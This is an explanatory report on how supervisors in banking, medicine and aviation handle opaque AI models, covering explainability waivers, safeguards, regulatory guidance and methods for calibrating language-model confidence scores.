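In an invented example, the bank wants a waiver for the language model that reads loan files, with the scorecard as the challenger. The bank takes 4,000 old loans, 200 of which ended in default, and has each model pick the 400 riskiest. The scorecard's list includes 80 of the defaults and the language model's includes 100. Sixty defaults are on both lists, so the scorecard alone caught 20 and the language model alone caught 40. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

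That is good evidence of better performance overall. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers also compare the models across scenarios with substantially different inputs, and this soon leaves too few defaults for a reliable comparison. If only 30 of the defaults were by self-employed borrowers, the language model might have caught six that the scorecard missed, and the scorecard three that the language model missed. The ratio is still two to one, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

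Testing a language model on old loans can also overstate its accuracy. If a borrower's employer went bankrupt a year after the loan, the model's training data may mention the bankruptcy, while the scorecard uses only facts that the bank had at the time. To rule this out, the bank would have to test the model on loans made after its training data ends, then wait to see which borrowers default.

The size of the improvement also depends on the challenger. A bank that compares its language model with a neglected scorecard will find a large gain, but a better scorecard would have provided part of it. Rudin's work suggests that this could happen with tabular data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that a joint 2023 report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute doubted that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. A supervisor could guard against a weak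 challenger by having an independent team build the best simple model it can.

The gain then has to cover the cost of the safeguards. If each default costs the bank $10,000, catching 20 more saves $200,000, or $50 for each of the 4,000 loans. Having an underwriter spend an hour on each file could cost more than $50.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply because the paper doesn't explain how to measure an explainability gap. A bank could measure it roughly by, for example, taking 500 refused applications, correcting the two main reasons given for each refusal, and rerunning the model. If the model still refused most of the applicants, the stated reasons would probably be leaving out a lot.

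Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that language models' lack of explainability may limit them to low-risk activities, so a language model that decides loans by itself would probably not qualify for their waiver. The waiver seems better suited to a conventional machine-learning model that works from a table of facts about the applicant, since Shapley values can give at least approximate reasons for its decisions. It could also suit a language model that only extracts facts for a scorecard.

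### Safeguards under the waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name the safeguards below but give a purpose for only some of them. The other purposes, and everything in the last column, are inferences from how the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent stability and repeatability tests, some by outside parties | Answers that change for no good reason | An error the model makes every time |
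| Ongoing monitoring of outputs | Performance that worsens as conditions change | Mistakes that take years to show |
| Stronger data governance | Wrong, outdated or unrepresentative data | Misuse of accurate data |
| Human oversight | Bad outputs that take effect unchecked | Errors the reviewer doesn't notice |
| Disclosure of how the firm has adjusted the model | Outsiders' inability to judge its reliability | Adjustments that don't work |
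| Circuit breakers, which halt the model automatically | Rapid damage in extreme conditions | Slow or ordinary-looking errors |
| Readiness to withdraw the model quickly | Continued harm after someone finds a flaw | Flaws nobody has found |

Most of these safeguards help with misjudged credit risk, which is only one of the risks an explanation guards against. None specifically targets discrimination, although the paper also calls for "enhanced risk management measures", which could include comparing approval rates between groups. And none would let applicants find out that the bank had counted someone else's arrears against them.

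Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in existing guidelines on model risk, which don't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model, and they think the guidelines should cover it. Singapore's central bank already has principles under which firms that use AI should let customers ask about its decisions, appeal against them and request a review. These principles come closer to helping the applicant whose arrears were wrong, but a customer who doesn't know that arrears were the problem will struggle to write a convincing appeal.

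Models that calculate a bank's minimum capital are a harder case. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and a model that underestimates risk lets the bank operate with less of it. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand well gave no confidence in its risk estimates. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, has since used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for some types of risk, or with a stricter minimum on the capital they calculate.

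The existing capital rules can also count against an accurate model if its results are counterintuitive. Banks that use their own models must show that the projected results are "plausible and intuitive". According to a 2024 report by two Dutch supervisors, AI sometimes gives counterintuitive results that are better estimates than those of traditional models.

### Positions of other supervisors

Few national authorities have issued detailed guidance on model risk, and most of that guidance doesn't mention explainability by name. The table compares several supervisors' approaches. The first five rows quote Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summaries of the documents, and the last row quotes the American guidance itself.

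| Supervisor and document | Key words | Consequence for a model that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| International Association of Insurance Supervisors, paper on AI, July 2025 | "complementary governance measures" | The insurer may use it with guardrails and human oversight |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority, principles, May 2023 | "merits and limitations" | The bank must tell the model's users about its weaknesses |
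| Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, draft guideline E-23, November 2023 | "understandable to relevant stakeholders" | Validators must check that the people concerned can understand it |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency, principles, November 2021 | "best available information" | Validators of a vendor's model may have to work with what they can get |
| Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, standards, November 2022 | "must not be considered fit for purpose" | The bank must reject a vendor's model that it doesn't fully understand |
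| Three US banking agencies, guidance, April 2026 | "may be more practical" | Validators may use benchmarking or interpretability measures instead of reviewing the theory |

The insurance supervisors' paper is the closest to the waiver, but it emphasizes simpler alternatives more. An insurer could use only simple, explainable models, or deploy complex ones with tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Complementary measures are for cases where the desired level of explanation is impossible, and the insurer should also document them. The paper doesn't make superior performance a condition for using these measures, at least in the summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

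Another of the insurance supervisors' options is to use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one. A bank could likewise use its scorecard for every loan decision and run the language model on the same files to flag cases where the results differ. If many of the flagged applicants had recently changed jobs for better pay, an analyst might find that the scorecard gave too much weight to time in the current job. The bank could then correct the points table, and the reasons for each refusal would still come from that table. The bank would lose some of the language model's accuracy, but it wouldn't need a waiver.

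The requirement in the Canadian draft depends on who the relevant stakeholders are, though the final guideline may word it differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences. Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, distinguished between them in practice by examining explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It looked at what drove a model's results and how the model behaved under different conditions.

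Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity, which raises the model's risk rating. A British bank with an opaque model can therefore expect more validation work, even if the model performs well. Switzerland's FINMA and Singapore's central bank have also begun to link the explanation they expect to the risk of the use, as has the EU's insurance authority in a February 2025 consultation paper.

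### Models from vendors

The UAE's rule against vendor models that a bank doesn't fully understand works well when the obstacle to understanding is the vendor's secrecy. It gives the bank a strong reason to demand a scorecard's points table or buy from another vendor.

But no disclosure would give a bank a full understanding of a large language model, so a literal reading of the rule bans banks from using one for anything the standards cover. A supervisor could avoid this by reading "fully understood" to mean that the bank knows the model's purpose, limits and error rates, but many opaque models would then pass. The literal reading would also have wide effects in Britain, where many firms in the survey mentioned earlier only partly understood the AI they got from third parties.

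American and Japanese supervisors have been more flexible. Under the US guidance of 2011, a bank that lacked full information about a vendor's model could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes, as in the tests that remove the applicant's letter or swap the neighbourhood. Benchmarking means comparing the model's output with that of another model. Neither method requires the vendor to reveal anything, but benchmarking can mislead if both models learned the same mistake from similar data.

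In the 2026 guidance, which replaced that text, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies acknowledge that a vendor might not share its code, data or methodology. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, its conceptual soundness and the data used to develop it. They don't explain how a bank should do this without the vendor's help, but they also recommend monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. A bank can use the results to justify an overlay, or manual adjustment to the model's output.

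More guidance on vendors may follow. In September 2026, four US agencies invited comments on proposed guidance for managing third-party risks in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### The American guidance of April 2026

The new guidance is known as SR 26-2, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

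In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept some substitutes for reviewing a model's theory and for validating it before use. When a bank uses a model before validation is complete, they ask it to disclose the model's limitations to the people concerned and to determine "appropriate controls" rather than compensating ones. The difference matters because a control can be appropriate without reducing the risk that validation would have addressed. For example, a limit of 100 loans a month would reduce the total damage from a discriminatory model but wouldn't make the model less discriminatory.

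Explainability has also become less prominent in American guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had addressed it in a 2021 handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook called for a decision on whether a model was explainable enough for its use if its conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate. It also told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook in April 2026, along with the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance mentions interpretability once and doesn't use the word "explainability".

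Because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, even these provisions don't apply to the language model that reads loan files. In the same April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". More than seven months later, the agencies did not appear to have published it.

Bankers and commentators disagreed about the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for making room for responsible innovation. The article agrees that the old framework didn't fit language models, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally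 a rule, although the agencies had called it guidance. The article suggests that examiners will keep asking questions under SR 26-2, whatever its label.

Supervisors still kept asking about AI. By June, examiners had begun to raise it in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that state examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

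### The OCC's framework for examiners

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on 4 November 2026 for evaluating banks' use of AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers programs that draft emails, not just systems more capable than people. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents (systems that can take actions as well as produce text), which SR 26-2 leaves out.

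The OCC's main suggestion is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It suggests rating a system by those consequences, by how much power to act the bank has given it, and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Under SR 26-2, an agent that only follows fixed rules would usually not count as a model.

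According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, the factors that could affect a system's risk rating still include explainability, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. The summary also says that, under the model risk management component, some established principles may be useful for generative AI, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks. Reasons to do so include the system's potential consequences, how quickly it changes, whether its answers vary between runs, and whether it depends on a vendor that keeps updating it.

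This adaptation could make the checks either stricter or looser. A bank could decide that a model its vendor updates monthly needs to be validated every month. It could also decide that full validation is pointless because the model will soon change, and rely on monitoring instead. Both decisions seem compatible with the summary, so an examiner would have to judge whether the bank had a good reason for its choice.

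The framework also does not specify how much explanation would be enough in a given case, at least as Morrison Foerster summarise it, and it sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Existing legal duties still apply, including the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The lawyers note that an opaque system may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

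Model risk rules demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Rating systems by their consequences partly resolves this problem. A bank can apply light controls to an opaque drafting assistant because little depends on it. But a language model that makes lending decisions would rate as high-risk, both because those decisions have serious consequences for applicants and because the model is hard to explain. The bank would then need either more explanation than it could supply or safeguards strong enough to make up for the missing explanation.

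### The dispute over waivers

The main argument for waivers is that refusing to use a good model also carries risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that a ban on complex models could keep banks and insurers from managing risks well and improving their service. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and calls traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible" for tools whose behaviour keeps changing. Its example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities. The piece argues that attackers probably have similar tools, so a bank is in more danger if validation rules designed for loan-loss models prevent it from using one for defence.

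This argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for lending. When a model reports a vulnerability, an engineer can try to reproduce it, and if the attack works, nobody needs to know how the model found it. A bank has no comparable way to confirm that it was right to refuse a loan, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay it. The bank can also use the scorecard instead, so it gives up less by doing without the language model.

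The main danger of a waiver is that the safeguards become paperwork. The bank would choose the challenger, run the comparison and write the report, and the supervisor might not be able to tell whether the work was good. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that supervisors will have to train their staff to understand what firms submit, and that this will be difficult because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to follow. A supervisor without that expertise could easily check only that every document is present. A log of an underwriter approving each of the model's recommendations, for example, is not evidence that the underwriter ever caught a mistake.

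Supervisors could reduce this danger by asking for results instead of descriptions. For example, they could have the bank add 100 files with known errors, such as another person's arrears, to its normal applications without telling the reviewers. Stopping 95 of the resulting bad decisions would be some evidence that the safeguards worked, but if they stopped only 40, the waiver would be hard to defend however complete the documents were. The bank would have to make the errors realistic, because reviewers may catch obvious ones and miss the kind the model makes.

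A waiver should also expire. The payment card standard described earlier requires an assessor to check compensating controls every year, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose a time limit for waivers. A model that clearly beats the bank's scorecard this year may not beat an improved scorecard in two years, and the bank has little reason to improve its scorecard while the waiver lasts.

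## Tested performance in place of explanation in medicine and aviation

Banking supervisors accept testing as a partial substitute for explanation. Medicine has long gone further, with doctors prescribing treatments that work even when nobody knows why. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge AI the same way, by whether it works.

### The argument from unexplained drugs

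Doctors used aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that doctors have sometimes harmed patients by relying on wrong explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. When causes are this poorly understood, London trusts a good trial more than a good explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is explainable will miss diagnoses it could have made.

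London argues that regulators should restrict hospitals' use of even an accurate model to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable. He thinks developers should first compare the model with usual care in trials that measure patient outcomes.

Explanations can also mislead the doctor who reads them. Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods are unlikely to explain a single patient's result in the way doctors want. For example, a heat map over a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to diseased tissue there or to a quirk of the scanner. A doctor will naturally assume it was diseased tissue. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi would instead use explanations to audit and monitor systems.

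*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. It argues that they can still make doctors and AI more accurate together, a claim that only trials with doctors can settle.

### The comparison with human decisions

Doctors can't fully explain their own decisions either. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the human brain a "black box" too, and adds that people easily forget this because they can so readily explain their decisions after the fact. A patient can question either a doctor or a language model, and in both cases the answers may not reflect how the decision was made. The difference is that talking with a doctor may bring out a fact the doctor had missed, and the doctor can then change the decision.

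*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions about whether further treatment is pointless. It suggests that people may be more transparent than an opaque model but predict less accurately. That possibility is a good reason to test doctors and models on the same cases, though the opacity of doctors' own reasoning doesn't justify accepting an untested model.

Some objections apply even to a perfectly reliable model. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain a decision give less respectful care. Chan would allow opaque models only for patients in desperate situations, or where the doctor can independently confirm the result, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestion. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when hospitals allocate scarce resources. A loan refusal is more like such an allocation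 than a prescription for lithium, because the person refused may want to contest it.

### Failures outside the test

A test covers only the conditions under which it is run. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models did well on images from the sources used in training but much worse on images from other hospitals, partly because they had learned to rely on shortcuts such as text markers on the films. Testing on images from other hospitals was enough to reveal the drop in accuracy, but finding the cause required methods for examining what the models responded to.

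A case from pneumonia care is harder to reconcile with London's position. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. More testing on the same kind of records would only have confirmed the prediction.

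London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, but that nobody had validated it for identifying who can safely do without that care. This is right, but someone first has to notice the difference, which is much easier when a doctor can read how the model uses asthma in its predictions. A trial of the network in use would also have exposed the problem, possibly after some patients had died.

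The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A lithium tablet has the same active ingredient in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Evidence about a model therefore goes out of date faster.

### Software whose basis a doctor can check

American law treats explanation and tested performance almost as alternatives. Since 2016 some software that supports medical decisions has not counted as a medical device, so its maker does not need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. The first comes from Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the others from Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026):

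1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

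The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January, sets out how the agency currently interprets these conditions. According to an article in the National Law Review, the agency will judge the fourth condition partly by how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. A doctor with seconds to act can't review much of the software's reasoning, however clear it is. Another article in the National Law Review advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and screens that support the doctor's own judgement.

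Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and recommends a drug, citing two test results and a treatment guideline. The doctor can look up all three and decide whether they justify the drug. That may be enough to meet the fourth condition, although the doctor still can't tell whether those results led the model to its recommendation. The condition makes sense if the doctor reaches an independent conclusion. But even a careful doctor could miss an allergy recorded on another page if the model's citations are accurate but leave it out.

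*FDA CDS Guidance* (Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, 2026) concludes that the FDA will apply the same test to generative AI as to any other software. This is an interpretation, since the FDA's guidance does not specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under this interpretation, a generative product that analyses scans is a device, while one that summarises records for a doctor may not be.

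### From a trial to conditions of use

If software counts as a medical device and is more than low-risk, its maker usually has to give the FDA evidence before selling it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices state the intended use, report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex and ethnicity, and describe known limitations in the labelling. A maker can also agree a change plan with the FDA in advance, listing the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks. The maker can then update the model within the plan without a new application. The plan therefore sets out which changes to a model require a fresh review, which banking guidance does not specify.

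These requirements are awkward for generative devices, since a general-purpose model will answer questions far outside any stated use. A maker can test the model on one task, but must then prevent, or at least discourage, its use for others.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, shows how evidence about a device shapes the conditions for its use. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a doctor interpreting the images. In the main trial, staff at ten primary care sites photographed patients' eyes, and a specialist centre independently assessed the disease using more detailed images. The table gives the results for the 819 patients with complete data.

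| | Device found disease | Device found none |
|---|---|---|
| Disease beyond the mild stage | 173 | 25 |
| No disease beyond the mild stage | 65 | 556 |

The device flagged 87% of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 90% of the 621 without it, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the developers had set in advance. Of the 238 patients it flagged, 73% had the disease.

A trial of this size gives much weaker evidence about subgroups. If 20 of the 198 patients had belonged to one ethnic group and the device had caught 17, the true detection rate for that group could plausibly have been from 62% to 97%.

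The FDA authorised the device for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss were to see a specialist instead. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and those who test negative return for screening in 12 months. This arrangement is close to London's proposal, and the camera rule removes one way the inputs could come to differ from those in the trial.

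IDx-DR's developers built it partly from separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye specialists look for, so it is not completely opaque. This matters because a 2025 review by Blackman found a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Why aviation can't rely on testing alone

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will hold. Aircraft software has traditionally been closer to structural engineering. Developers write requirements, trace each part of the code to one of them, and test the software. A neural network that recognises runways has no line of code for "runway", so developers can't trace its behaviour in this way.

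Testing can't fill the gap for the most critical functions. If a system fails at a rate of $p$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is about $e^{-pn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $p$, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Regulators want catastrophic failures on large airliners to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

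The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to replace some of the missing traceability. Developers would have to show that their data are correct and representative, and that the model will perform adequately on data it has not seen, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback on Initial Regulatory Guidance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). EASA wanted this to open the black box "as much as practicable".

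### Safety risk mitigation

In a concept paper from March 2024, EASA accepted that developers may not always be able to make a model's inner workings clear enough. They can then add a layer of protection called safety risk mitigation. Whether they need it depends on how far they have met the objectives for explainability and learning assurance, how much in-service experience there is with the system, how much authority the system has, and how critical its function is.

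One of the agency's examples is a monitor that checks the model's output, with a conventional system ready to take over. For instance, a neural network might use a camera to guide an aircraft down to a runway while a separate monitor, written as ordinary code, compares each command with fixed limits on speed and rate of descent. If a command is outside these limits, the monitor disconnects the network and switches to conventional guidance. Nobody needs to know why the network issued the command, and engineers can verify the monitor in the traditional way.

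The benefit depends on how independent the monitor is from the network. If the network issued a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed one in 1,000 of those commands, one would get through every 10 million hours. But if both relied on the same camera, low sun could blind them together. If that raised the monitor's miss rate to one in ten, a dangerous command would get through once in 100,000 hours. EASA therefore says developers may have to show that the protection is sufficiently independent of the model. Even an independent monitor would miss a command that stayed within the limits but steered toward the wrong runway.

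EASA lets the extra layer make up for partly unmet objectives on explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. The payment card industry's rule for compensating controls is similar in that it ties each control to the risk the missing requirement addressed. A bank supervisor could likewise let human oversight make up for a weak explanation, but never for a missing test for discrimination.

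An early product, PilotEye, uses a learned model to spot other aircraft and alert the pilot. According to AOPA, the American pilots' association, it supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems rather than replacing them. If it misses a glider, the pilot is in much the same position as without it, unless having it has made them look out of the window less. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported in June that PilotEye's developer was seeking certification at level C, the middle of a five-level scale that runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Regulators had completed two of four audits by then.

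### The state of the European rules

EASA's requirements for AI in aviation are not yet binding. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight and leaves generative AI for later. The assurance required would depend on a system's level of authority and its effect on safety, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to fit the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September 2026 the agency was still moving toward those requirements, according to Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

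EASA (2026) has also published a draft of its next concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to systems that a person supervises remotely and to systems that operate without supervision. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes their use of safety risk mitigation as a way to manage advanced automation. If that description is right, the agency may be moving away from treating mitigation mainly as a remedy for opacity.

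### The burden of proof and the speed of discovery

In medicine and aviation, a company seeking approval for a product generally has to prove that the product is safe before anyone relies on it. American bank supervisors don't usually approve lending models in advance. Instead, the bank validates the model, and examiners may review that work later. A bank that uses a vendor's model has to judge it without much of the evidence the vendor holds, whereas a medical device maker has to produce comparable evidence itself.

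Regulators in both fields ask for less when someone checks the output. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify what it produces. The FDA's fourth condition is based on similar reasoning. A bank could apply this reasoning to a model that extracts facts from loan files, since a loan officer can verify them, but not to a model that predicts whether the applicant will default.

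Errors also come to light at very different speeds:

| System | When a false alarm comes to light | When a miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | At the specialist's examination | At the next screening, or when sight worsens |
| Aircraft detection | Within seconds, if the pilot looks and sees nothing | Within seconds if the pilot sees the aircraft, otherwise perhaps after a near miss |
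| Loan decisions | Usually never, because the bank refused the loan | After months or years, when the borrower defaults |

The eye trial avoided this problem because the specialist centre assessed patients regardless of the device's result, so the researchers could count both kinds of error. A bank could do something similar by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. If it made 200 such loans of $10,000 each, and lost half the principal on each of 30 defaults, it would lose $150,000 before counting interest from the other loans. In return, it would learn that about 85% of the applicants its model refused would have repaid.

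## How confidence scores are computed and calibrated

A confidence score is a number produced with each output and meant to show how likely that output is to be right, so that a bank can have people check the doubtful ones. The bank could also learn how often its model was wrong by lending to a random sample of refused applicants, but the results would take months or years and cover only those applicants.

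The language model that fills in fields for the scorecard might read a file, enter "two" for the number of accounts in arrears, and attach a score of 0.95. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one answer from uncertainty about the question as a whole. If a page of the file is badly scanned, the model's answer may vary between one, two and three accounts. A measure of that variation is useful, but it is not the probability that "two" is right.

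### The probability of a sentence

The score that takes the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model already calculates. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write the answer in exactly those words. Suppose the model would write "Two" with probability 0.4, "Two accounts" with 0.3, "There are two" with 0.2 and "Three" with 0.1. The probability that it would answer "two" in some form is 0.9, although no single wording has a probability above 0.4.

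Long answers also get low probabilities because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each multiply to 0.60. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as having little theoretical justification. The mean can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. In a 20-token sentence where the token for the number of accounts has a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99, the mean is 0.96.

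Even an exact sum of the probabilities of all the wordings would only give the probability that the model answers "two". That equals the probability that two is correct only if the model's tendencies match the facts. For example, a model that learned a common misconception from its training data will give the false statement a high probability because people often write it.

An answer the model ranked lower can also be the correct one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models and found that in 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, the model had assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to the correct concept at the point where it settled on an answer.

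Token probabilities tend to be too high in models that reason before answering. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens get probabilities close to 1 even if the earlier reasoning was uncertain.

### Confidence in words

A bank can ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a number between 0 and 100. This works even with closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that a model's stated confidence can be more reliable than its token probabilities after the model has been trained on human preferences.

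A confidence score that a model states is generated text, like its account of its reasons, and may partly reflect the wording of the request. A related method, called P(True), uses a prompt containing the model's own answer, some alternatives, and a question about whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true".

### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

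Another approach is to run the same file several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs return two accounts, the score is 0.9. The runs need some randomness, because at a temperature of zero they would almost always agree.

Counting is easy when the answer is a number. For free text, someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues automated this in a method called semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings:

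1. The model answers the same question about ten times.
2. A second language model checks pairs of answers. If each implies the other, they go into the same group.
3. The program estimates the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$, either from the token probabilities or from the share of answers in the group.
4. It then calculates the entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.33, and a split of five, three and two gives 1.03. A bank would still have to use checked cases to measure the error rate at each entropy level, because entropy is not the probability that an answer is wrong.

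The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while P(True) and the ordinary entropy of the wordings both scored about 0.70.

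The grouping step can misjudge whether two answers mean the same thing. When a model was asked when a television service was launched, it answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. The program treated these as different meanings, which made the model look uncertain. In a loan file, "two accounts in arrears" and "two accounts in arrears, one since cleared" are equivalent for some purposes but not for others.

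### Classifiers trained on activations

A developer with access to the model's activations can train a separate classifier, often called a probe, to predict errors. The developer records the activations as the model answers questions with known answers, then fits a simple formula that separates right answers from wrong ones.

A probe can detect errors that sampling misses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used questions about common misconceptions, on which models often repeat the same false answer. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 on a measure equivalent to AUROC, and probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92. But a probe depends on its training examples, and in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a similar classifier performed worse on questions from a different source than its training questions.

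### Calibration and expected calibration error

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed accuracy. If $\hat{p}$ is the score, perfect calibration means that for every value $p$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

so that 80 of every 100 outputs scored 0.8 are right. To measure how far a model is from this, testers sort its outputs into $M$ bands by score. In each band $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

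$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented decisions:

| Confidence | Decisions | Share right | Gap | Share of all decisions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **0.78** | | **0.07** |

The ECE is 0.07. Someone who took the scores literally would expect 850 right decisions and get 780.

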